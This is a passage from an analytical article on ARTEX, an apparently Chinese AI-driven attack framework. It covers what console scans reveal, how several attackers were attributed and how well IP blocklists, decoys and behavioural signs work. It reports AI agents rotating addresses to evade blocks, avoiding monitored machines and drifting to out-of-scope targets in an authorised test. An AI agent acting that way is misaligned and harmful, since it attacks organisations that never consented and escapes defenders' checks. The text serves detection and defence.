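The 10.6% is neither an estimate of the share of consoles run by criminals nor a minimum for that share. A TechRadar subheading may lead readers to treat it as a minimum, because it summarises the figure as "at least a tenth" used alongside "other malicious tools".

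One reason is that the "threat" category includes Cobalt Strike, which both testers and criminals use, and Adaptix C2, an open-source program for similar work. It also includes ScopeSentry, the scanning platform from ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27. A tester who installed ARTEX and ScopeSentry to examine a client's network would be among the 155. Red teams need attackers' tools to imitate attackers, so a well-equipped team would look suspicious by this measure.

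The 155 also leave out many possible criminals. They exclude any attacker who keeps ARTEX on one server and everything else on another, a sensible precaution because losing one server leaves the other running. A scanner also cannot detect tools that accept no connections from the internet.

Two imaginary populations show how little the 10.6% reveals. Both contain 1,465 hosts, and in both of them 155 run another tool.

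| Population | Attackers' hosts | With another tool | Other operators' hosts | With another tool | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly attackers | 1,000 | 100 | 465 | 55 | 68% |
| Mostly testers and researchers | 100 | 50 | 1,365 | 105 | 7% |

Attackers make up two-thirds of one population and 7% of the other, and the 7% figure is below the supposed minimum. Choosing between the two populations would require knowing how often each kind of operator puts a second tool on the same server, and nobody has published that.

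The percentage also depends on whether it includes the two uniform blocks. If none of the 650 hosts in those blocks ran another tool, all 155 hosts that did would be among the remaining 815, or 19% of them. That figure would describe the distinct-looking deployments better, but it would still be the share of hosts running certain software, not the share run by criminals.

Of the overlapping tools Poireault mentions, CyberStrikeAI appeared on the most hosts. Other hosts had PentAGI, HexStrike AI or RedAmon, another AI-driven testing tool. Silas Cutler, the Censys researcher, concluded that operators "appear to be using multiple agent frameworks side by side". That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't establish what the operators were using the frameworks for. A criminal might want a second framework in case the first fails, while a security company might install both to compare them.

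### Open directories and model gateways

The 32 open directories are better evidence of what operators were preparing to do. They contained tools for several stages of an attack, including post-exploitation kits, which an intruder uses after breaking in. Some held stagers, which are small programs that fetch larger ones, or implants. An intruder leaves an implant on a victim's machine to keep access to it, so implants would be of little use to someone who only wanted to see what ARTEX looks like.

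A red team might, though, if its client had agreed to a full imitation of an attack. Records help more than tools in telling the two apart. A folder of stolen customer files, or a chat where the operator asks where to sell them, is very hard to explain as authorised work. Investigators have found such records on open servers, but the published total of 32 does not separate directories that held them from those that held only tools.

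Forty-three hosts also had gateway or reseller software. A gateway passes users' requests to language model providers and can spread them over many accounts. Reseller software adds customer accounts and billing. Companies use gateways for ordinary reasons, such as controlling what their staff spend, so the software is not itself a sign of crime. The operators may have run the gateway and ARTEX on one machine for convenience.

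When an attacker buys model access through a reseller, the model provider sees the reseller's account. Closing that account may cut off many customers without identifying any of them. The attacker in the South Korean bank case probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, according to a CrowdStrike passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). Some of the 43 hosts could belong to attackers, and some to people who sell model access to ARTEX operators.

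### Researchers and testers

The Hacker News cautions that some operators are certainly not criminals, and Alum writes that some of the consoles in the Censys count probably belong to authorised testers. Neither says how many. A scanner cannot check whether an operator has a client's permission, because that permission is usually given in a private contract.

Joensen (2026) describes one such installation in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*. Joensen's company, Baldur Security, connected ARTEX to the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and told it to attack the company's own domain. Although the test was clearly authorised, the framework quickly began reasoning about other companies that resembled the target and were out of scope.

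A count of good and bad operators would make the line between legitimate and illegitimate consoles seem clearer than it is. A tester with a valid contract could run a console that attacks a company that never agreed to be tested. The company would see the same traffic as in a criminal attack, and the tester might not notice until someone complained.

Contact with a honeypot is probably a better sign of unauthorised use than a second tool on the same host, because honeypot operators do not hire the people who attack them. The more than 80 addresses that the Shadowserver Foundation matched with its honeypot records in November are therefore more suspicious than most, although some could have been running research scans or tests that strayed out of scope.

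### The attacker in the South Korean bank case

CrowdStrike traced the attacks on South Korean financial institutions to an operator who had left files in open directories. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, describes how one server led to another:

1. CrowdStrike linked all the attacks to one IP address.
2. That address hosted an ARTEX installation and an open directory. A document in the directory contained instructions in Chinese for a language model to carry out penetration tests.
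3. The document also contained the address of a server in Hong Kong, which CrowdStrike judged to be the attacker's main infrastructure.
4. More open directories on the Hong Kong server held ARTEX configuration files and the attacker's past sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The targets in these records included institutions that had already reported breaches. In the article that Bot Mutiny summarises, BleepingComputer considered this overlap enough to link the files to the attacks with high confidence.

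CrowdStrike was less sure about the attacker, and had only moderate confidence that they were a Chinese speaker who wanted money. In intelligence work, moderate confidence usually means that a conclusion is plausible and rests on credible information that is not strong enough for certainty. According to The Korea Times, CrowdStrike based this judgement on the use of a Chinese-developed tool and the Chinese-language prompts.

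Using ARTEX is weak evidence that someone speaks Chinese, for the same reasons that the interface language is. The prompts are much better evidence, since people usually write to a chatbot in a language they know well. But the long document of testing instructions in the open directory could have been copied from someone else, so prompts typed during a session would be stronger evidence.

The evidence of motive is also mixed. The attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data and which Telegram groups deal in it, but according to Bot Mutiny, the records showed no specific plan for making money from the banks' data. The attacker may have stolen the data first and looked for buyers afterwards, which would still be financially motivated but would suggest an opportunist more than an established criminal business.

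In another session, the attacker asked Claude to write a résumé for a security researcher, giving an age of 26 and a home in China's Guangdong province. This led to headlines about a possible suspect, but the details are uncertain. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) notes that the user had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19. The résumé could describe the attacker, a friend or an invented applicant.

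Coker writes that CrowdStrike thought the personal details in the files probably belonged to the attacker. Stanciuc (2026), in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*, writes that the company could not firmly link them to the attacker. Both accounts can be true, because CrowdStrike could have considered the link likely without being able to confirm it. Reuters called a phone number in CrowdStrike's report, and the man who answered said he knew nothing about the matter.

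South Korean police were more cautious still, warning that an IP address cannot establish where an attacker is. They had connected 28 IP addresses to the attacks by October 8 and said that the attacker had used most of them to hide the real source. They had not determined whether the attacker was one person or a group. Renting a server in Hong Kong therefore does not establish that the attacker was there, in Guangdong or anywhere else.

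### Other identified attackers

Poireault gives neither a confidence level nor the evidence for Microsoft's attribution of the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940. The name suggests that Microsoft has not fully established the group's identity or origin, because it uses "Storm" and a number for such groups. Microsoft can still be confident that one group carried out several attacks without knowing exactly who its members are or who pays them.

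Poireault also lists CovertNetwork-1658 as another name for Storm-0940, but in 2024 Microsoft used that name for a network of hijacked routers through which Storm-0940 and others sent their traffic. An attack sent through a hijacked home router appears to come from that home, which makes it harder to locate the group.

Crafty Falcon, the group in India's November warning, used ARTEX with PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI. Poireault again reports no confidence level or basis for this. The three tools are a poor way to recognise the group, because anyone can get them and Censys found 70 hosts with two of them.

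CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another group, which attacked several high-value targets with ARTEX, DeepSeek and another commercial model. CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for groups it connects with China. Security companies name groups independently, so VAPOR PANDA could overlap with a group that another company tracks under a different name. The number of names in the news is therefore not a reliable count of attackers.

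Police made the most concrete identification. The Russian-language report *8,2 млн записей, 90 организаций, 1 бывший пентестер* (Antipov, 2026) describes an extortion case in Seoul with seven suspects. The alleged leader is a 32-year-old former penetration tester who taught himself hacking from blogs and other material, then worked at a security company from 2019 to 2022. Police say the group stole 8.2 million records from more than 90 South Korean organisations, including hospitals, universities and golf clubs. It demanded a total of 360 million won (about $270,000) from 38 of them.

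According to the police, the attacks began in September 2025 with ordinary tools for finding weaknesses in websites. The alleged leader added generative AI at the end of August 2026, and the investigation found that the group had used ARTEX. The group used AI against 60 of the victims. Because officers arrested the alleged leader on October 15, those 60 attacks must have taken place within about seven weeks, while the other 30 or more were spread over a longer period. The police account does not establish how much of the faster pace was due to ARTEX.

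Police identified the alleged leader from server logs, not by scanning for consoles. They had been arresting suspected accomplices since July, people who allegedly phoned victims or sent them threats. No court has yet tested the allegations. The case suggests that some ARTEX operators are neither foreign spies nor honest testers, because the suspect had worked as a tester and allegedly attacked organisations in the country where police arrested him.

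Reports from inside consoles and victims' networks add evidence of criminal and espionage use, but less evidence of who was responsible. Check Point's researchers saw attacks in ARTEX control panels, which is more direct evidence of use than finding another tool on the same host. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes ARTEX-assisted break-ins with more than 270 commands in an hour. That pace suggests automation, but it is consistent with either espionage or crime.

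The security company Darktrace investigated three ARTEX cases. Citing its work, Cox writes that ARTEX users "appear to include" Chinese hackers engaged in espionage, and adds that others want money. The FBI's list of targets, which Cox repeats, covers government, healthcare, telecommunications, legal services, defence, finance and semiconductors around the world. These targets are not conclusive evidence of motive either, since a spy might want a law firm's files to learn about a negotiation and an extortionist might want them to threaten the firm.

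These identified attackers are a handful of people and groups, while roughly 3,000 consoles were online when the final week of the December count began. Six attackers with ten consoles each would account for 60 of those, or 2%. One of them might be the bulk buyer behind the two uniform blocks, but none of these accounts makes that connection. The named attackers are also not a representative sample, because investigators learned about them after they demanded money, left their own files in public view or broke into organisations that called for help.

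### Hosting networks

Alum reports that the larger of the two uniform blocks, with 493 consoles, was on networks of the hosting company PEG Tech, and the smaller, with 157, was on those of another hosting company, Yancy Limited.

PEG Tech's consoles were spread over 13 blocks of 256 addresses each. About one in seven of those 3,328 addresses showed an ARTEX console, an average of 38 per block. Yancy Limited's consoles were mostly in a single range of 65,536 addresses, where they occupied about one address in 400.

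The 493 PEG Tech hosts could be a few dozen physical servers or fewer. Hosting companies often rent out machines that have dozens of IP addresses, and a program can answer on all of them at once, so every address on a machine would have the same open ports. This may be a simpler explanation than the bulk buying and template that Censys suspects.

Researchers could test this by comparing the cryptographic keys that servers present for remote administration. These keys normally differ between machines, so 38 addresses with the same key would probably belong to one server, or to servers copied from one disk image. If all 38 also went offline in the same second, a single server would be much more likely. The result would change the estimate of the operator's computing power but would not identify the operator.

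None of this shows that PEG Tech or Yancy Limited runs the consoles, and Alum notes that Censys does not claim they do. A hosting company rents out machines, and the customer decides what to install. It may also lease a range of addresses to a smaller company that rents them out, so the business named in the address records may never have dealt with the operator. A large number of consoles on a company's network is a reason to ask it questions, but blaming it would take further evidence, such as a record of ignoring repeated complaints about attacks.

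PEG Tech was already prominent before the code came off GitHub. Oasis Security, a South Korean threat intelligence company, tracked ARTEX servers from September 23 to October 3 and found 359 addresses. As reported by 방 (2026), in *신한 공격 추정 AI 해킹도구 아르텍스, 한국서 4개 발견*, 196 of them were on PEG Tech's network. Comparing this with the Censys figures gives a rough idea of where the growth took place:

| Network | Oasis Security, September 23 to October 3 | Censys, November 3 and 4 |
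|---|---|---|
| PEG Tech | 196 (55%) | 493 (34%) |
| All others | 163 (45%) | 972 (66%) |
| Total | 359 | 1,465 |

The number of consoles on PEG Tech rose about two and a half times, while the number elsewhere rose sixfold, or fivefold without Yancy Limited's 157. One bulk customer at PEG Tech therefore cannot explain most of the growth in October. The comparison is rough because the two companies scan differently. Oasis Security also accumulated its total over 11 days, which would make the growth look smaller than it was.

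Oasis Security also saw many ARTEX addresses on a network of the Chinese technology company Tencent. Nine of its 359 addresses had traces of CyberStrikeAI, and others had traces of tools such as GoPhish, which organisations use to test their staff with fake phishing emails but criminals also use for real phishing. Oasis Security warned that the tools on a server may not all belong to one attacker, since different customers may have rented it at different times. This is less of a problem for the Censys overlaps, because Censys deletes a service within days after it disappears.

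### Countries

The most useful country breakdown is also from Oasis Security. It found ARTEX in 14 countries and territories:

| Server location | Addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 236 | 65.7% |
| Mainland China | 53 | 14.8% |
| Hong Kong | 39 | 10.9% |
| Singapore | 12 | 3.3% |
| Japan | 5 | 1.4% |
| South Korea | 4 | 1.1% |
| Eight others | 10 | 2.8% |

Most of the servers were in the United States, although ARTEX is a Chinese program and most of its consoles are in Chinese. The source explicitly warns against inferring an operator's country from the server's, because attackers can rent servers in countries where they do not live.

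The United States may rank first only because one customer chose a single hosting company, PEG Tech. If all 196 PEG Tech addresses were among the 236 in the United States, excluding them would leave the country with 40 of 163, or 25%. Mainland China would then have the most servers, with 33%, and Hong Kong would have 24%.

A server's reported location is an estimate. Researchers usually look up the IP address in a database, which may record where the company that holds the address is registered instead of where the machine is. An address range can also move to another country when its holder leases it out, and the database may take weeks to show the change. If the console is behind a proxy, the database gives the proxy's location, which could be on a different continent from the console.

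The figures also predate much of the tool's spread. Oasis Security stopped collecting data five days before the removal, and its 359 addresses equal only about 4% of the December total. The English translation came out later, and hundreds of new consoles a week then appeared, so the shares may have changed a great deal by late November.

The number of consoles hosted in a country is a poor guide to its risk of attack. Oasis Security found only four ARTEX addresses in South Korea at a time when an ARTEX operator was breaking into the country's banks from servers that included one in Hong Kong.

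The server's country matters to investigators because it affects which courts can order a hosting company to preserve its records or hand them over. If about two-thirds of the servers were in the United States, American authorities could seek records for most of them without another government's help. Those records might include the customer's payments and login IP addresses, which, unlike the console's language and location, could identify an operator.

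## How long a list of console addresses stays useful

A defender with a list of console addresses can block traffic from them, search old logs for earlier contact with them, or report them to their hosting companies. Blocking loses value within days as consoles move. A log search stays useful until the defender's logs expire, which may take months. A hosting company can shut a console down only while it is running, but may be able to look up the customer long afterwards.

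### How quickly the addresses go out of date

In the December count, the median lifespan of an ARTEX console was 8 days, and 17% of consoles lasted at least 30 days. If a researcher listed 1,000 consoles, each on the day it first appeared, about 500 of the addresses would still show a console 8 days after being listed, and about 170 would after 30 days.

The real list would go out of date more slowly, because many consoles were still running when the count ended. Of the consoles that Validin first saw at least 30 days before the end of the count, about 40% lasted 30 days. At that rate, 400 of the 1,000 would remain after a month, and a firewall that still used the whole list would be blocking 600 addresses with no visible console.

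A list of consoles that are already online goes out of date at a different rate. Suppose that every day, ten consoles for Kettle, the imaginary program from the earlier examples, start and stay online for 2 days, and another ten start and stay online for 40 days. On any day, 20 short-lived and 400 long-lived consoles are online.

| Days after listing | Still running, from a list of new consoles | Still running, from a list of all consoles online |
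|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 50% | 76% |
| 30 | 50% | 24% |

The online list does better at first because it contains few short-lived consoles. By day 30 it does worse, because its long-lived consoles were on average halfway through their lives when the researcher listed them. Real lifespans vary much more than in this example, so the online list might never fall behind, but a defender should still ask which kind of list they have.

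A cumulative list is the worst kind for blocking. If the researchers had released all 8,427 addresses with the article on December 4, ten days after the count ended, most would have been out of date. About 3,000 consoles were online at any one time in the final week. Given a mean lifespan of 22 days, roughly 1,900 of them would still have been online on December 4, less than a quarter of the list.

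### Blocking the wrong party

Hosting companies reassign addresses, so a small online shop could be given one that firewalls around the world are blocking, and some customers would be unable to open its website. The owner may never learn why, since a firewall that drops a connection usually sends no explanation. Nobody has measured how many former ARTEX addresses now belong to someone else.

Giving every entry an expiry date limits the damage from outdated entries. Rechecking the address before renewing the block is better still, but a console that has disappeared from a scan may only have moved behind a firewall while its operator keeps attacking from the same server. When a console disappears, a defender could replace the block with an alert for any connection from that address.

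Some defenders block whole address ranges so that they don't have to track individual addresses. Censys found 493 consoles in 13 ranges on PEG Tech's network, and blocking those ranges would also have blocked 2,835 addresses that showed no console. If the console operator rents all of those addresses, blocking them does no harm and also covers any consoles that appear there later. PEG Tech could check who rents them in its customer records, but an outsider can't.

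### The address that a victim sees

Blocking a console's address stops an attack only if the attack comes from that address. It often may not.

| Route of the attack | Address in the victim's log |
|---|---|
| Directly from the server that runs the console | The console's |
| Through another rented server | That server's |
| Through a residential proxy | A household's |
| Through a supplier the attacker has already broken into | The supplier's |

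A residential proxy service sends its customers' traffic through home internet connections. Cisco Talos reports that AI attack frameworks use such services, citing Hephaestus as an example. When a bank is attacked this way, its logs record the household's IP address instead of the console's, and blocking that address may lock out one of the bank's own customers.

ReversingLabs' analysis of 184 operator builds from 11 ARTEX forks, published as detection guidance, suggests that blocking an IP address delays an attacker only briefly. According to The Hacker News, the analysis found agents that replaced blocked addresses within minutes and changed their user-agent label with each burst of password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts).

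An operator can leave a console in place for 8 days, the median lifespan, and still replace the address that attack traffic comes from within minutes of its being blocked. If each new address lasted five minutes before a defender blocked it, an attacker would use 288 in a day, and a weekly scan for consoles might find none of them. The summary in The Hacker News does not state how many of the 184 builds replaced addresses within minutes, or whether ReversingLabs saw this in real attacks or in tests.

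File hashes do not solve the problem, because a victim's machine has no ARTEX program file to check them against. The hashes of those 184 builds are more useful to investigators who have seized a server.

### Searching old logs

An address that is no longer worth blocking can still reveal a past break-in. The Hacker News argues against relying on indicators but agrees they are worth checking against historical logs.

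The search works best with the dates when the scanner saw each console. If an address showed a console from October 16 to 24, contact with it on October 20 is worth investigating, but contact in July may have nothing to do with ARTEX. Allowing a few days on either side is sensible because a console usually runs longer than its recorded lifespan.

How long the list stays useful to a defender depends on how long the defender keeps its logs. When the December count came out, a company that keeps logs for 90 days could have searched back only to September 5. It would have missed any attack in August, when the FBI says attackers were already using ARTEX.

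Outgoing connections to a console's address deserve attention first. Scanners constantly contact public servers, so an incoming connection from that address may be only a failed attempt. An outgoing connection from a company computer is harder to explain. Cisco Talos found ARTEX deployed alongside the remote-control tools VShell and AdaptixC2, and a machine infected with such a tool may connect to the attacker's server for instructions.

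Some victims can use a published list only to search their logs for past intrusions. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's account of VAPOR PANDA, the China-linked group that used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from October 17. CrowdStrike published its report on October 29, so any addresses in it would have come too late to protect those organisations during the campaign, but could have helped them find out whether the group had got in.

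### Reporting consoles to hosting companies

A useful report gives the hosting company the address, port and exact time of the sighting, with the time zone, so that the company can identify the customer who was renting the server. It should also include any evidence of an attack, because running ARTEX isn't illegal in itself. If a report listing new consoles sits in a queue for a week, nearly half of them will have disappeared.

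Alum urges hosting companies to look for consoles in their own address ranges. A company that does this avoids the delay of waiting for someone else's list. The approach also suits the two blocks of identical servers that Censys found. Alum calls bulk deployment from a template a pattern that "an abuse desk can find with one query", and the company can then check whether one customer is paying for all the servers. A single investigation could deal with hundreds of consoles, which is the best argument for collecting addresses.

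Researchers could easily overestimate the success of such a campaign. If they reported 1,000 new consoles and 500 were offline 8 days later, the reports might have achieved nothing, because about 500 would have disappeared anyway. In the 2024 operation against illicit copies of Cobalt Strike, 86% of the reported addresses went offline within the week. To judge a similar result for ARTEX, researchers could first report a random half of their list and compare how many consoles in each half go offline. Delaying the other reports would leave some attackers' servers running longer, so researchers might prefer to compare the result with earlier weeks.

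### Signs that carry over between forks

The alternative to a list is to watch for behaviour that stays the same when the attacker changes addresses or switches to another fork.

| Sign | Cases behind it | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in attempts exactly one second apart | Unknown | Monitoring scripts, or a program retrying an old password |
| More than 270 commands in an hour | At least one intrusion | Software installation and administrators' scripts |
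| Contact with a decoy | All 59 test runs | Internal security scans and curious employees |

The Hacker News lists the one-second interval among the behaviours that carry over. A program that waits one second between attempts is more regular than any person typing passwords. The number of accounts tried helps separate attacks from accidents, because a forgotten program usually retries one account, while password spraying tries many.

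An attacker can evade this check by adding a random delay, and individual victims of a large campaign may not see the pattern. Storm-0940 made 2,900 attempts a minute in the ConnectWise campaign. If those were spread evenly over 2,250 tenants, each tenant would have received about one every 47 seconds.

Huntress reports more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. It refers to "intrusions", so it presumably saw at least two, but the pace may come from only one. Few people could keep up that pace by hand, but ordinary administration software can run hundreds of commands in a few minutes.

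If a company has 5,000 computers and legitimate software exceeds the threshold on ten of them each day, it gets 3,650 false alarms a year, perhaps for one real intrusion. Exempting the known administration accounts might cut the false alarms to ten a year, but an attacker who took over one of those accounts would then go unnoticed.

Huntress also lists "zz" strings and leaked "intent IDs", which are probably labels the framework uses to track its tasks. These should cause fewer false alarms because ordinary software is unlikely to produce them. But a fork's developer can remove them more easily than the speed, which is much of the reason to use ARTEX.

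Counting commands requires monitoring software on the computer under attack. According to Trent, VAPOR PANDA's agents deliberately avoided machines with such software. A company that monitors its office laptops but not its older servers could miss the whole intrusion.

The best-tested sign is contact with a canary, a decoy such as a fake password or storage folder that no employee needs. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 ARTEX runs in Amazon's cloud, all of which touched a canary, most within five minutes. If the true rate were 95%, 59 independent runs would all touch a canary about one time in 20, so the result does not rule out an occasional miss. The rate also depends on the number and placement of decoys, and Tracebit ran these tests itself.

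Attackers with valid credentials are harder to notice. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. Such a secret works like a password for a program that an organisation allows to act in its cloud account. The attackers' agents could use it to sign in as the program and take further actions inside the organisation.

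The Hacker News recommends watching for an application that grants itself new credentials, which would let an attacker keep access after the owner replaced the stolen secret. Some applications renew their own credentials routinely, so a change outside the normal schedule is more suspicious than a scheduled one. Replacing a secret as soon as it leaks is better than waiting for such a change, and it works whatever address the attacker uses.

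### Detection companies and the FBI

Much of this advice comes from companies that sell what they recommend. Huntress monitors customers' computers, Tracebit sells decoys, Microsoft sells security software for the cloud accounts it describes, and Alum's employer sells server monitoring. Intezer would gain if customers stopped relying on lists, and Censys, which published Lake's advice, would gain if customers paid for fresher scan data.

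The FBI has no such product, and its advice combines the two approaches. Its November warning, which the local news site JC Post reprinted, lists indicators and describes the attackers' methods. It also urges organisations to strengthen the systems that ARTEX tends to exploit, including supplier portals, employee applications and older services that get less attention than a company's main website. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* emphasises that many of the intrusions used trust that organisations had already granted, a method that blocking addresses does little to stop.

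The FBI's position supports the companies' main point but does not endorse any particular product. It is not fully independent evidence, because the FBI's warning draws on security companies' research, including the Censys count. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the December notice widened the warning from ARTEX to the whole class of AI attack frameworks and updated the indicators and the advice on securing systems. The bureau evidently still considers address and file lists worth publishing.

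Speed is the hardest problem for all of these methods. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access in under three hours, so an alert read the next morning may be too late. Cisco Talos warns that people may be unable to assess an attack and respond in time, and stresses rapid containment, such as disconnecting an affected computer from the network. Software can do this automatically, but each false alarm then interrupts somebody's work. Contact with a well-placed decoy is a reasonable trigger for automatic containment, but a burst of 270 commands would need more evidence.
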